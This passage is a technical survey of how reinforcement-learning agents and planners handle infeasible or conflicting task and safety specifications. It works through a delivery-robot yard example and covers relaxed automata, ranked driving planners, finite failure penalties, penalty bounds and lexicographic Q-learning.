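If no policy can satisfy the formula, this reward gives the agent little or nothing to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a target area that a ground robot can't reach because heavy rain has surrounded it with water. Its solution is a relaxed product, in which each action combines a physical move with a choice of which label the automaton should read, whether or not that label is true.

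False labels have a violation cost. If $\ell$ is the true label and $X$ is the set of labels that would allow the automaton's transition, the cost depends on the distance

$$D(\ell, X) = \min_{\ell' \in X} \big(\text{number of statements on which } \ell \text{ and } \ell' \text{ differ}\big)$$

This is zero when the true label allows the transition. The resulting reward has the general form

$$\text{reward} = \text{progress} - \beta \times \text{violation}$$

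where progress means reaching accepting states and $\beta$ is the price of a violation. Cai and colleagues show that the relaxed product always offers some way to meet the acceptance condition. Their stated aim is to meet that condition first, and then to reduce the violation cost.

An agent can meet the relaxed condition without doing the task, even though this approach sounds like it puts the task first. Suppose the ledge is closed and the formula is "eventually reach the door, and always stay out of the closed part". Under Wait, the robot stays at the start and has the automaton read "at the door" once. That one statement is false, so the violation cost is 1. Detour also has a violation cost of 1, for its step in the closed part, and Direct has a violation cost of 3. Wait and Detour tie, and if the shorter route wins ties, the robot stays at the start with the parcel.

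To prevent this, the designer can split the formula into a hard part and a soft part. The robot keeps an ordinary automaton for "eventually reach the door" and a relaxed one for the rule about the closed part. It then has to go to the door, and it chooses Detour because the penalty is 1, compared with 3 for Direct.

In *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, Cai, Mann and colleagues (2022) put obstacle avoidance ahead of the task, which is the opposite of making the task mandatory. Their formulas include both avoiding obstacles and visiting target regions. But their path planner only considers collision-free movements, so obstacle avoidance is a hard constraint in practice, and the robot gives up any target it can't reach. This is sensible when the obstacles are walls.

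Their method starts with a planner that searches the relaxed product for the path that minimises distance plus $\beta$ times violation, with $\beta$ much larger than 1. The method then cuts the path into short trips and trains a separate policy for each one, because a single policy for a long mission tends to collect small rewards along the way instead of reaching its destination. On each trip, the agent gets a negative reward for a collision and a large positive reward at the destination. It also gets a small reward whenever it comes closer to the destination than at any earlier point in the episode. The agent doesn't have to follow the path exactly, which helps because the planner doesn't account for how the robot steers.

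In the experiments, a simulated car had to keep visiting three regions and its starting point, but obstacles surrounded the second region. A simulated quadrotor had a similarly impossible task in three dimensions. Cai and colleagues report that their method had better learning curves than several alternatives, including a reward that directly combined acceptance and violations. When they removed the obstacles around the second region, the robots completed the tasks exactly.

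They also placed 12 target regions at random in each environment and repeated this 50 times. An earlier method by some of the same researchers found no plan when obstacles surrounded a target, while the new method always found one. These success rates measure only whether a method found a plan, not whether a trained robot could carry it out.

Both the 2021 and the 2022 papers also define impossible tasks narrowly. They call a task feasible if some policy satisfies the formula with any probability above zero. In the original yard, Ledge satisfies both parts of the formula with probability 0.8, so the task is feasible, and it would still be feasible if the ledge worked once in a hundred runs. For feasible tasks, both papers state the objective as a policy with a success probability above zero, so a robot that almost always fails can meet it.

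### A ranked planner for driving

In 2026, Halder and colleagues returned to planning with a known model. They use signal temporal logic, which applies the same kind of formulas to measured quantities such as speed and distance. It also gives each formula a number that is negative when the vehicle violates the formula and more negative the worse the violation.

Halder and colleagues give the example of a broken-down car in the lane. They rank avoiding collisions first, making progress second and staying in the lane third, and sort violations of each into levels, where 0 means no violation. A trajectory that passes the car and returns to the lane scores $(0, 1, 1)$. One that stays in the lane and makes little progress scores $(0, 5, 0)$, and one that hits something scores $(1, 4, 0)$. Passing and returning is therefore best. If staying in the lane ranked above making progress, the second trajectory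 would score $(0, 0, 5)$ and be best instead.

The levels have two purposes. Like the tolerance on goal probabilities, they make the ranking less sensitive to tiny differences at the top. In an example from Halder and colleagues, costs of $(3.005, 100)$ would otherwise rank ahead of $(3.006, 2)$. The levels also allow the planner to turn the whole ranking into a single number, by giving each specification its own group of binary digits. In the example, this number is

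$$32 \times \text{collision} + 4 \times \text{progress} + \text{lane}$$

The three trajectories score 5, 20 and 48. Progress violations go up to level 6 and lane violations up to level 3, so together they can add at most 27, which is less than the 32 for a collision. A trajectory with a collision therefore always scores worse than one with only delays and lane departures. An ordinary solver can minimise the score without comparing the specifications one at a time.

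But levels can also reverse the order of two trajectories. If one makes slightly more progress than the other and both fall into the same level, the one that stays in its lane better ranks higher, even if it makes less progress. In a simple test problem with 10,000 random variants, Halder and colleagues found that finer levels brought the result closer to that of the exact ranking.

Halder and colleagues then tested the planner with 12 ranked specifications on 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic situations for testing motion planners. The standard method, which optimises one specification at a time and holds the earlier results fixed, found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. In the others, its solutions were nearly as good as the new planner's, but it took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.38 seconds for the new planner. They also compared their solver with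 five others that evaluated about the same number of trajectories. Their solver did at least as well as random sampling in 93.1% of scenarios, and at least as well as Frenetix, the closest competitor, in 74.2%. These percentages include ties, so we can't tell from them how often the new solver was better.

The planner may still be too slow for a real car. In the detailed driving test, the car follows each plan for only 0.2 seconds, but calculating a new one takes 0.38 seconds, so the planner would fall behind unless it ran on faster hardware or with fewer samples. Halder and colleagues intend to run real-world tests but haven't reported any.

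That test put the car at a busy intersection, where it had to turn left while an ambulance approached from behind. The car moved to the right to let the ambulance pass, returned to its lane and started to cross. Another driver then cut in, so the car braked hard and followed that vehicle through. As in the 2013 planner, how violations were measured affected the route. With a measure based only on a violation's duration, the car drove off the road to make way for the ambulance and never returned to its lane. It returned quickly when the measure combined duration with distance.

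These results show that the solver minimises violations well in the order it is given, but they provide little evidence about whether that order is right. In the CommonRoad tests, keeping to the schedule ranks last of the 12 specifications, and staying in the lane ranks sixth. With that ranking, a car behind a broken-down vehicle would wait rather than leave its lane to stay on schedule, as long as waiting broke no higher-ranked rule. The same algorithm can therefore make the task nearly mandatory in one example and almost optional in another, depending on the ranking.

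### When the task shouldn't come first

In the planner from 2013, the task outranks even the most important rule. If obstacles block both lanes, the car drives on the sidewalk, because only the obstacles are off limits. It does this whether it is carrying a patient to hospital or delivering a pizza, since the objective doesn't include the purpose of the journey. Tůmová and colleagues mention Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as a case where the priorities should be reversed. Under those laws, a robot may disobey an order when a human life is in danger, so its task ranks below a safety rule.

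Halder and colleagues treat deliberate violations as a last resort. Their system first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every specification, and may then try to repair one that doesn't. It uses the minimum-violation planner only if both attempts fail. Because the violations are intentional, Halder and colleagues say that a safety operator or an automated verification system should approve the manoeuvre. Without approval, the vehicle performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. The approver can therefore decide that the journey isn't worth the violation. That judgement is harder than the planning, but their work doesn't cover the approval system that would have to make it.

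Approval also can't make up for a missing rule. When Reyes Castro and colleagues ran their planner without any road rules, the car took the shortest route around the obstacles and used the sidewalk. Adding some rules but not others can make the outcome worse. Suppose the yard has a vegetable garden that nobody thought to protect, and a route through it reaches the door in 5 steps. With no rules, the robot takes Direct, which needs 4 steps and avoids the garden. Once the designer adds the rule about the closed part, the route through the garden becomes the fastest one without a violation, so the robot takes it on every delivery. A system like the one Halder and colleagues describe would never ask for approval, because the route satisfies every listed rule.

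## How large a finite penalty has to be

A designer who finds the strict ranking too rigid can use a finite penalty $F$ for failure instead. The robot still behaves as if goal probability came first when $F is high enough, but with a lower $F$ it accepts some failures in exchange for fewer steps and violations. With $w = 4$, the yard's four policies have the following costs.

| Policy | Expected cost | $F = 5$ | $F = 20$ | $F = 100$ |
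|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | $F$ | **5** | 20 | 100 |
| Ledge | $6 + 0.2F$ | 7 | **10** | 26 |
| Detour | 14 | 14 | 14 | **14** |
| Direct | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Ledge is better than Wait when $6 + 0.2F < F$, or $F > 7.5$. Detour is better than Ledge when $14 < 6 + 0.2F$, or $F > 40$. So the robot waits when $F$ is below 7.5, takes the ledge when it is between 7.5 and 40, and takes the detour when it is above 40. Direct is worse than Detour for every $F$.

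The 40 is the price of an extra parcel. Leaving $F$ aside, Detour costs 8 more per run than Ledge and delivers 0.2 more parcels per run, so each extra parcel costs $8 / 0.2 = 40$. In general, a more reliable policy beats a less reliable one when

$$F > \frac{\text{extra cost per run}}{\text{extra goal probability}}$$

The threshold also depends on $w$, and equals $20 + 5w$ for any $w$ above 3. Setting $F = 50$ therefore sends the robot on the detour at $w = 4$, where the threshold is 40, but not at $w = 10$, where it is 70. If a designer raises $w$ without also raising $F$, the robot may start losing parcels.

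The threshold rises much further when the two routes differ only slightly in their probability of reaching the goal. If the repaired ledge works 999 times in 1,000, and the detour costs 5,009 and includes 1,000 violations, the threshold is $5{,}003 / 0.001$, or about 5 million. If the ledge failed only once in a million runs, the threshold would be about 5 billion. Nobody would set the penalty for losing a parcel that high, which is a point in favour of finite costs. At $F = 10{,}000$, the robot takes the repaired ledge, breaks no rule and loses one parcel in 1,000.

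### Paying to give up

Kolobov and colleagues developed the finite version for planning problems in general and called it fSSPUDE. Their penalty $D$ plays the same role as $F$. The obvious rule, applying $D$ and stopping when the agent enters a dead end, has two defects. The planner doesn't know in advance which states are dead ends, and a state from which the agent could still reach the goal can get a worse value than a dead end.

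Suppose $D = 100$ and the only action available in some state costs 10.1 and leads to the goal with probability 0.1 and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost from that state is $10.1 + 0.9 \times 100 = 100.1$, slightly worse than being in a dead end. Raising $D$ doesn't necessarily help, because in the general form of this example the action's cost rises with $D$ and the expected cost from the state is always a little more than $D$.

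Kolobov and colleagues therefore put a cap on the cost of every state:

$$J(s) = \min\Big\{D,\; \min_{a}\Big[c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,J(s')\Big]\Big\}$$

The inner part is the usual Bellman equation. The outer minimum lets the agent give up in any state and take a penalty of $D$. In their concert example, $D$ is the ticket holder's loss from missing the concert, and the ticket holder stays at home if getting there would cost more. Wait is the equivalent choice in the yard. When $F$ is below 7.5, the robot would lose more than it would save by trying even the ledge.

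This problem is no harder than an ordinary shortest-path problem. Kolobov and colleagues prove this by adding to every state an action that has cost $D$ and leads to the goal with certainty. Every state then has a sure way to reach the goal, so value iteration works from any starting values and there are no traps to remove. With a finite penalty, failure is therefore equivalent to reaching the goal at a cost of $D$.

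### When the finite and infinite versions agree

Kolobov and colleagues state a theorem that links this version to their two-stage ranking. Every problem has a finite threshold, and for any $D$ above it, the finite and infinite versions have the same set of optimal policies. In their proof sketch, they observe that as $D$ grows, any policy with less than the best goal probability eventually becomes worse than one that achieves it. The threshold is finite because a problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many non-random policies. The smallest gap between two different goal probabilities is therefore above zero, and a finite $D$ is enough to make closing it worthwhile.

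That argument covers goal probability but not the choice between policies with equal goal probability, where the theorem seems too strong. In the small problem from earlier, the cheap action has a goal probability of 0.95 and an average cost of 1.05 over successful runs, or 1.1 over all runs. Suppose we add an action that costs 1.08 and leads to the goal with probability 0.95 and to the dead end otherwise.

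The two actions tie on goal probability, so the two-stage method compares 1.05 with 1.08 and takes the action with the lower value, 1.05. The finite version also counts what failed runs accumulate before they fail. For any $D$ above 2, however large, it compares $1.1 + 0.05D$ with $1.08 + 0.05D$ and takes the new action. A very large finite penalty therefore reproduces the criterion of Trevizan and colleagues, which includes failed runs in the average, and not the two-stage ranking. For most designers this is probably an improvement, since it counts harm on the way to a failure.

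Below the threshold, a finite penalty $D$ can give an action that often fails the same expected cost as one that never does. Kolobov and colleagues give an example with three states: a start, a goal and a dead end. One action costs 3 and always reaches the goal. The other costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, so at $D = 4$ its expected cost is also $1 + 0.5 \times 4 = 3$. With larger numbers, the failure rate can be much higher. At $D = 100$, an action that costs 1 and succeeds 2% of the time has an expected cost of 99, the same as an action that costs 99 and always succeeds.

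Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose $D$, but they think it is usually easy to guess by inspecting the problem. They chose $D = 500$ this way for their 21 benchmark problems. The resulting policies were optimal under both versions on every problem, and the finite-penalty solver was at least ten times as fast as the two-stage method. However, they checked the guess by also running the two-stage method, so a designer who uses a finite penalty to avoid that method cannot check a guess the same way.

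A further test used $D = 5 \cdot 10^8$ to check whether the speed depended on a small penalty. A planner that starts with a cost of 0 for a dead end and adds 1 at each update needs $D$ updates to reach the right value. However, solving took at most 1.5 times as long, because the solver had routines that recognised most dead ends and immediately set their cost to $D$. With those routines switched off, solution times rose by orders of magnitude.

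### Making an unsafe state bad enough

A designer who cares more about the rule than the parcel needs a violation cost $w$ large enough to keep the robot out of the closed part. At $F = 100$, Ledge costs 26 and Detour costs $10 + w$, so $w$ has to be above 16. This calculation requires knowing every route. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a sufficient penalty from only the highest and lowest reward per step, the discount factor and a number of steps $H$.

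Thomas and colleagues define $H$ through irrecoverable states, in which no violation has happened yet but no action can prevent one. A car travelling too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian is in such a state. They assume that a violation follows within $H$ steps of entering an irrecoverable state. They also make unsafe states absorbing, so an agent that enters one stays there forever and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step.

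The bound comes from comparing the best case for an unsafe action with the worst case for a safe one. At best, an unsafe action earns $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and $-C$ from then on. At worst, a safe action earns $r_{\min}$ forever. Both discounted totals contain the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which cancels, so the safe action wins if

$$r_{\min} > (1-\gamma^{H})\,r_{\max} - \gamma^{H} C$$

Solving for $C$ gives

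$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

The table below gives the bound for $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1. The last column converts a reward of $-C$ at every step forever into an equivalent single penalty on entry, $C/(1-\gamma)$.

| Steps $H$ before the violation | $\gamma^H$ | $C$ must exceed | As a single charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
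| 100 | 0.366 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 151 | 15,120 |

For $H = 10$ the required penalty is small. An agent that gets stuck forever already loses all its future rewards, so $C$ only has to outweigh what the agent can gain in ten steps. But the bound grows exponentially with $H$, because the factor $1/\gamma^H$ doubles with about every 69 steps added to $H$.

The result applies only when a safe action is available. If the car is already too fast, every action is unsafe, and the inequality doesn't favor braking over accelerating. The guarantee also covers only safety, so a robot that stands still forever satisfies it. If every route to the goal passes through an unsafe state, a penalty above the bound resolves the conflict by making the robot give up the task. Violations in the yard aren't absorbing, since the robot walks out of the closed part and carries on, so the formula can't supply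 a value for $w$.

The proof assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random outcomes, in which a "safe" action leads to a violation with probability below some level $p$, and an unsafe one does so within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. As $C$ grows, the safe action loses up to $pC$ and the unsafe one may lose as little as $q\gamma^H C$, so a large penalty helps only if $q\gamma^H$ is greater than $p$. Yet Thomas and colleagues note that $q$ can't be greater than $p$. If so, no $C$ satisfies their condition when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the extension offers no guarantee. This makes sense because if two actions carry almost the same risk, a penalty for violations barely separates them, however large it is.

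Their practical algorithm learns a model of how the robot moves, predicts ten steps ahead, and recalculates $C$ from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. They tested it on four simulated robots (a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid) that earn reward for moving forward. A violation meant falling or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. Compared with four safe-learning methods that don't learn a model, the algorithm earned similar or better rewards with far fewer violations. The experiments don't test the guarantee, since the true $H$ is unknown for these robots. If $H$ were 100 instead of 10, the calculated $C$ would be about 16 times too small for rewards between 0 and 1.

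### Discounting and distant violations

Dividing by $\gamma^H$ compensates for discounting, which reduces the weight of future events. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a violation 20 steps away has a weight of $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. A penalty of 100 then counts as only 12 in the current decision, so a designer who wants it to count as 100 has to set it to about 820. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the same violation keeps 82% of its weight.

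Discounting shrinks failure penalties even more, because the designer often applies them at the end of a run. If runs have a time limit of 100 steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, a failure penalty of $F = 40$ is worth about 0.001 at the start. For the penalty to be worth 40 at the start, $F$ would have to be about 1.5 million.

Discounting also gives the robot a reason to delay a violation. Suppose the ledge is closed, there is no time limit, and the robot can stand still at a cost of 1 per step. Standing still forever has a discounted cost of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Detour costs 6.5 for its steps and $0.66w$ for its violation, so its total exceeds 10 when $w$ is above about 5.3. Above that value, each further step of standing still lowers the expected total cost, so the robot never leaves. Without discounting, standing still forever would have infinite cost, and the robot would take the detour even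 at $w = 1{,}000$. Here the discount factor alone determines whether the robot delivers the parcel or obeys the rule, although most designers choose it for other reasons.

### The Minmax penalty

In *ROSARL* ("reward-only safe reinforcement learning"), Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for a sufficient penalty when rewards are not discounted. In their setting, every run must end in a goal state, and some of these are unsafe. They call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state. Unlike the bound for absorbing states, this definition still makes sense when some risk is unavoidable.

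Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter, here $L$, is the largest expected number of steps to the end of a run, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to end. The controllability, here $\kappa$, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, it takes the largest difference, over all states, in the probability of ending safely, and then picks the pair for which this difference is smallest. The Minmax penalty is

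$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{L}{\kappa}$$

or $-R_{\min}$ if that is larger. This is the same kind of ratio as in the yard. The top is the most that a policy could gain in reward by being unsafe, and the bottom is the least that it could lose in safety.

The paper's example is a chain of four states. One action leads straight into an unsafe state, and the other leads to the goal in two steps. Each step has a reward of $-1$ until the run ends, and 0 after that. If entering the unsafe state also has a reward of only $-1$, the agent goes there because the run ends sooner. Here $L = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, so the formula gives 2, and any penalty above 2 does make the agent go to the goal. As the outcomes become more random, $\kappa$ falls. When the two policies differ by only 0.2 in their probability of ending safely, dividing by $\kappa$ multiplies the penalty by five.

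Read literally, the definition of controllability would make $\kappa$ 0 and the penalty infinite even in a simple maze without randomness, because two policies that reach the goal by different safe routes have the same probability of ending safely. Nangue Tasse and colleagues say $\kappa$ is 1 in such a case, and in the chain they leave out policies that differ only in actions with no effect. The definition presumably has to exclude every pair of equally safe policies.

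According to the 2023 theorem, whatever the task's rewards are, the optimal policy is safe if the penalty is above the Minmax value and unsafe if it is below. The second claim is too strong, because a penalty below the Minmax value is unsafe for some rewards but not all. For example, if a robot is one step from its door and one step from a pond, and the task's rewards lie between $-1$ and 0, the diameter and the controllability are both 1, so the Minmax penalty is 1. A penalty of 0.5 for the pond is enough to keep the robot out if the step to the door has a reward of 0. If that step has a reward of $-1$, the optimal policy under the same penalty is to enter the pond.

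Later versions of the work make more careful claims. A 2024 workshop poster by Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, also called *ROSARL*, defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that gives safe optimal policies regardless of the task's rewards. It states, without proof, that this value lies between two bounds based on diameter and controllability, and that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently on large problems. The abstract of *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple rule for learning a penalty and claims no exact threshold.

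The 2023 algorithm uses the same rule in practice. While learning the task, the agent records the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state. The penalty is the difference between them, and whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with minus that amount. Leaving out the division by $\kappa$, as the algorithm does, would be correct only without randomness. But accidents lower the value estimates, which widens the difference and raises the penalty. Because the algorithm records running extremes, the penalty can grow but never shrink, even if an early estimate turns out to be far too low.

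Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this first in a grid with a goal, a wall and a square of lava. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step, and a random action replaced its choice with probability 0.25. The learned penalty balanced failures and training time well. More randomness led to a larger learned penalty and longer, safer routes, but the failure rate still rose because the agent started next to the lava.

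They then used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI, and changed one task so that any collision ended the run with a reward of $-1$. The comparison included TRPO, a standard training algorithm, and two methods with a cost limit of zero, one of which adjusts its penalty during training. All three earned high returns but kept crashing. TRPO with the learned penalty crashed far less and earned somewhat less. This is good evidence against a penalty of 1, but the main comparison has no TRPO agent with a larger fixed penalty, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from learning the penalty and how much from making it larger.

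### Why not use an enormous penalty?

Every bound gives only a minimum penalty, and a penalty far above it can slow training. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5 in the lava grid. Training took longer to converge with the large penalties, while the small ones produced unsafe policies. When Thomas and colleagues fixed $C$ by hand, a larger $C$ similarly led to substantially fewer violations but slower progress on the task, because the agent explored more cautiously.

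For example, the agent in the lava grid keeps an estimate for each action and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new result. With a penalty of 1,000, one random slip lowers the estimate by about 100, and the agent then needs 44 accident-free tries of that action to bring the error down to 1. It may rarely try the action again, because its estimate is now so low. With a penalty of 10, the same slip lowers the estimate by only about 1.

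Rare failures are even harder to learn from. With the repaired ledge and $F$ at 5 million, failures add an average of 5,000 to the cost of a run, but 999 runs in 1,000 cost just 6. After 100 runs, there is a 90% chance that the robot hasn't failed, in which case the average cost it has observed is still 6. Estimating the true average cost with a standard error of 500 would take about 100,000 runs. Kolobov and colleagues' planner could use a penalty of half a billion because it knew the probabilities, whereas an agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate them from its own failures.

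Where the penalty applies can matter as much as its size. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) trained two common safe-learning methods in Safety Gym with a cost only for being in a hazard. Neither method eliminated violations, even with a cost limit of zero. The paper then added a cost for every step that brought the robot closer to the nearest hazard. With this change, one method reached zero violations but did badly at the task, while the other came close to zero and still did well.

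An evolutionary search for a better compromise started with 50 random cost functions and repeatedly kept and altered the best tenth. The winning function adds a cost in a band around each hazard, so the robot is penalized before it breaks the rule. With this function, both methods reached zero violations on the task used for the search and on three others, but earned somewhat less reward. A hand-made safety margin three times the usual size also eliminated violations, but reduced reward much more.

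## Safety ranked first

A designer can also reverse the order. The robot then minimises its expected number of violations, maximises goal probability among the policies that tie, and finally minimises steps among those still tied. In the yard it takes the ledge, because Ledge and Wait both have no violations but Ledge delivers four parcels out of five and Wait delivers none. Detour always arrives, but its one violation eliminates it in the first comparison.

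If the owner closes the ledge, waiting becomes the only policy without a violation, so the robot stays at the start with the parcel on every run. More training won't change this, because waiting is the optimal policy.

| Yard | Robot takes | Parcels per 1,000 runs | Violations per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | Ledge | 800 | 0 |
| Ledge closed | Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Ledge open, but wind blows the robot into the closed part once in a million runs | Wait | 0 | 0 |
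| Ledge closed, and blocking the entrance counts as one violation per run | Detour | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The main drawback of this ranking is inaction. With the wind, a million runs on the ledge would deliver about 800,000 parcels and cause one violation, and the robot gives up those parcels to prevent that one violation. The task-first robot made the opposite mistake when it committed a million violations for one extra parcel.

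The robot waits only if blocking the entrance counts as less than one violation. It would still wait if blocking counted as 0.99 of a violation. If blocking counts as a full violation, Wait and Detour tie at one violation each, and the robot chooses Detour because it is more likely to reach the goal.

The second criterion also matters. If a designer ranks violations first and steps second, and leaves out goal probability, the top-ranked policy is Wait even when the ledge is open, because Wait takes 0 steps and Ledge takes 6.

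### Which axiom the ranking gives up

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. It compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and each policy in the yard produces one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that four axioms are enough to represent preferences by a single number per outcome, with the better lottery having the higher average. The axioms are:

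- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ as $r$, then $p$ is at least as good as $r$.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order.
- Continuity: if $q$ lies between $p$ and $r$, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

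Safety-first preferences violate Continuity. Hausner showed in 1954 that the other three axioms still lead to expected utilities, but each utility is now a list of numbers that the agent compares lexicographically. His theorem doesn't say how long the list has to be. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, add an axiom that reduces it to two numbers. They call it Safety First. If $o^{\dagger}$ is an unsafe outcome, and $p$ and $q$ are any lotteries without unsafe outcomes, then

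$$\varepsilon\,o^{\dagger} + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q \qquad \text{for every } \varepsilon > 0$$

where $\prec$ means "is worse than". Let $p$ be a delivery without violations and $q$ be waiting. Waiting is then better than a near-certain delivery with a one-in-a-billion chance of a violation. No mixture of $p$ and $o^{\dagger}$ is exactly as good as waiting, because a mixture with any risk is worse and one with no risk is better.

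A single reward can't express a strict preference for safety over task completion. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for a safe delivery, 0 for waiting and $-M$ for a safety violation. A delivery attempt with violation probability $\varepsilon$ is worth $1 - \varepsilon(1 + M)$ on average, which is better than waiting whenever $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(1+M)$. With $M$ at one million, the robot accepts any risk smaller than about one in a million. A larger $M$ lowers that limit but never to zero.

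Scoring lotteries by something other than averages doesn't help either. At every probability of safety there are better and worse lotteries, so each probability needs its own interval of scores, and the intervals can't overlap. Each interval therefore contains a fraction that no other interval contains. But the probabilities between 0 and 1, unlike the fractions, can't be numbered one after another, so there can't be an interval for every probability.

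The resulting utility is $(0, u')$ for a safe outcome with ordinary utility $u'$, and $(-1, 0)$ for an unsafe one. The first number averages to the probability of safety minus 1, and the second averages to the expected reward with unsafe runs counted as zero. If a delivery is worth 1, Ledge scores $(0, 0.8)$ and Wait scores $(0, 0)$.

Direct and Detour both score $(-1, 0)$, although Direct breaks the rule three times and Detour once. After one violation, neither further violations nor delivering the parcel changes the score. This is reasonable if a violation is a catastrophe, but in the yard a robot that has already broken the rule would have no reason to leave the closed part. Minimising the expected number of violations avoids this problem, so the two ways of putting safety first can give different results when some violation is unavoidable.

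For a run of several steps, Shakerinava and colleagues also assume that past events don't affect preferences about the future. If $e$ is the event at the current step and $\tau$ is the rest of the run, the utility is

$$u(e \cdot \tau) = \big(u_1(\tau),\; (1 + u_1(\tau))\,r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big)$$

unless $e$ ends the run. The factor $1 + u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the rest of the run stays safe. If the robot earns 10 now and has a 10% chance of a violation later, the 10 counts as 9.

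Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a lexicographic MDP has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Constrained MDPs have neither guarantee, and their best policy may have to randomise, as it did under Otsubo's ceiling on failures. The proof for lexicographic MDPs assumes that every component of the utility is discounted. The probability of safety in the formula above isn't discounted, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the safety-first case.

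These results are about preferences that should hold in every environment. In one known yard, a large enough finite $w$ can still send the robot over the ledge. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simple reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

### Why thresholds break Q-learning

Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$, one for each pair of state and action. Each value estimates the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. After every step, the algorithm uses the Bellman equation to move the estimate for that step's state and action towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

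Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári extended this in 1998 to thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which keeps a separate table for each objective. In each state, the agent finds the actions that are good enough on the first objective, then picks the one that is best on the second. "Good enough" can mean above a fixed threshold or, in later versions, within some slack of the best action's value.

The Bellman equation works because the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. This is no longer true when there is a threshold on the total number of violations. Suppose a robot's route has two corners. Cutting each one saves time but counts as one violation, and the designer accepts one violation per run. At the first corner, the table gives a total of 1 for cutting, because its values are calculated as if the robot will behave perfectly afterwards, so cutting appears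 acceptable. At the second corner, the table doesn't include the first violation, so cutting appears acceptable again, and the robot commits two violations.

Slack has a similar problem, which Tercan and Prabhu (2024) demonstrate with a small maze in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. In the maze, reaching the goal ranks first and avoiding bad tiles second, but the problem doesn't depend on which objective ranks first. The goal is two steps from the start, with a bad tile in between, and a four-step detour avoids the tile. The agent receives a reward $R$ only on reaching the goal.

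With $\gamma = 0.9$, the direct path is worth $0.9R$ and the detour about $0.73R$, so the slack must be at least $0.171R$ to allow the detour. On the last square before the goal, entering the goal is worth $R$, while bumping into the wall and entering one step later is worth $0.9R$, so the slack must be below $0.1R$ to rule out the bump. No slack meets both conditions unless $\gamma$ is below about 0.62. If the designer allows the detour, the agent can therefore bump into the wall next to the goal forever. Each bump looks like a one-step delay, and the second objective doesn't reward moving because the square isn't a bad tile.

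Tercan and Prabhu write that the Bellman equation doesn't hold in lexicographic MDPs, while Shakerinava and colleagues prove that greedy choice works in them. The two papers define "lexicographic MDP" differently. Tercan and Prabhu's definition includes thresholds, which cause the Bellman equation to fail, and a strict ranking without thresholds doesn't have this problem.

### Keeping the tolerance small

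Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, stay close to a strict ranking. Their value-based algorithm also has one table per objective, and in each state it repeats the following step for every objective in order of priority:

$$\Delta \leftarrow \{a \in \Delta : Q_i(s,a) \ge \max_{a' \in \Delta} Q_i(s,a') - \tau\}$$

The set $\Delta$ starts with all actions and shrinks to those within the tolerance $\tau$ of the best. The agent then picks at random from those that remain.

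Skalse and colleagues prove that this converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the problem is finite, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of two actions. The last condition presumably applies only to actions whose values differ. If it included exact ties, the smallest difference would be zero and no positive tolerance would qualify, yet the lower objectives are there to break such ties.

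In practice, nobody knows the smallest difference before training. For an arbitrary tolerance, Skalse and colleagues prove that the eventual loss on the first objective is at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

A loss of $\tau$ at every step adds up to exactly this total, $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. If the first objective counts violations and $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 0.01 can therefore add one discounted violation per run. A similar bound can be proved for the second objective, but no comparable bound holds for the third or lower objectives without further assumptions.

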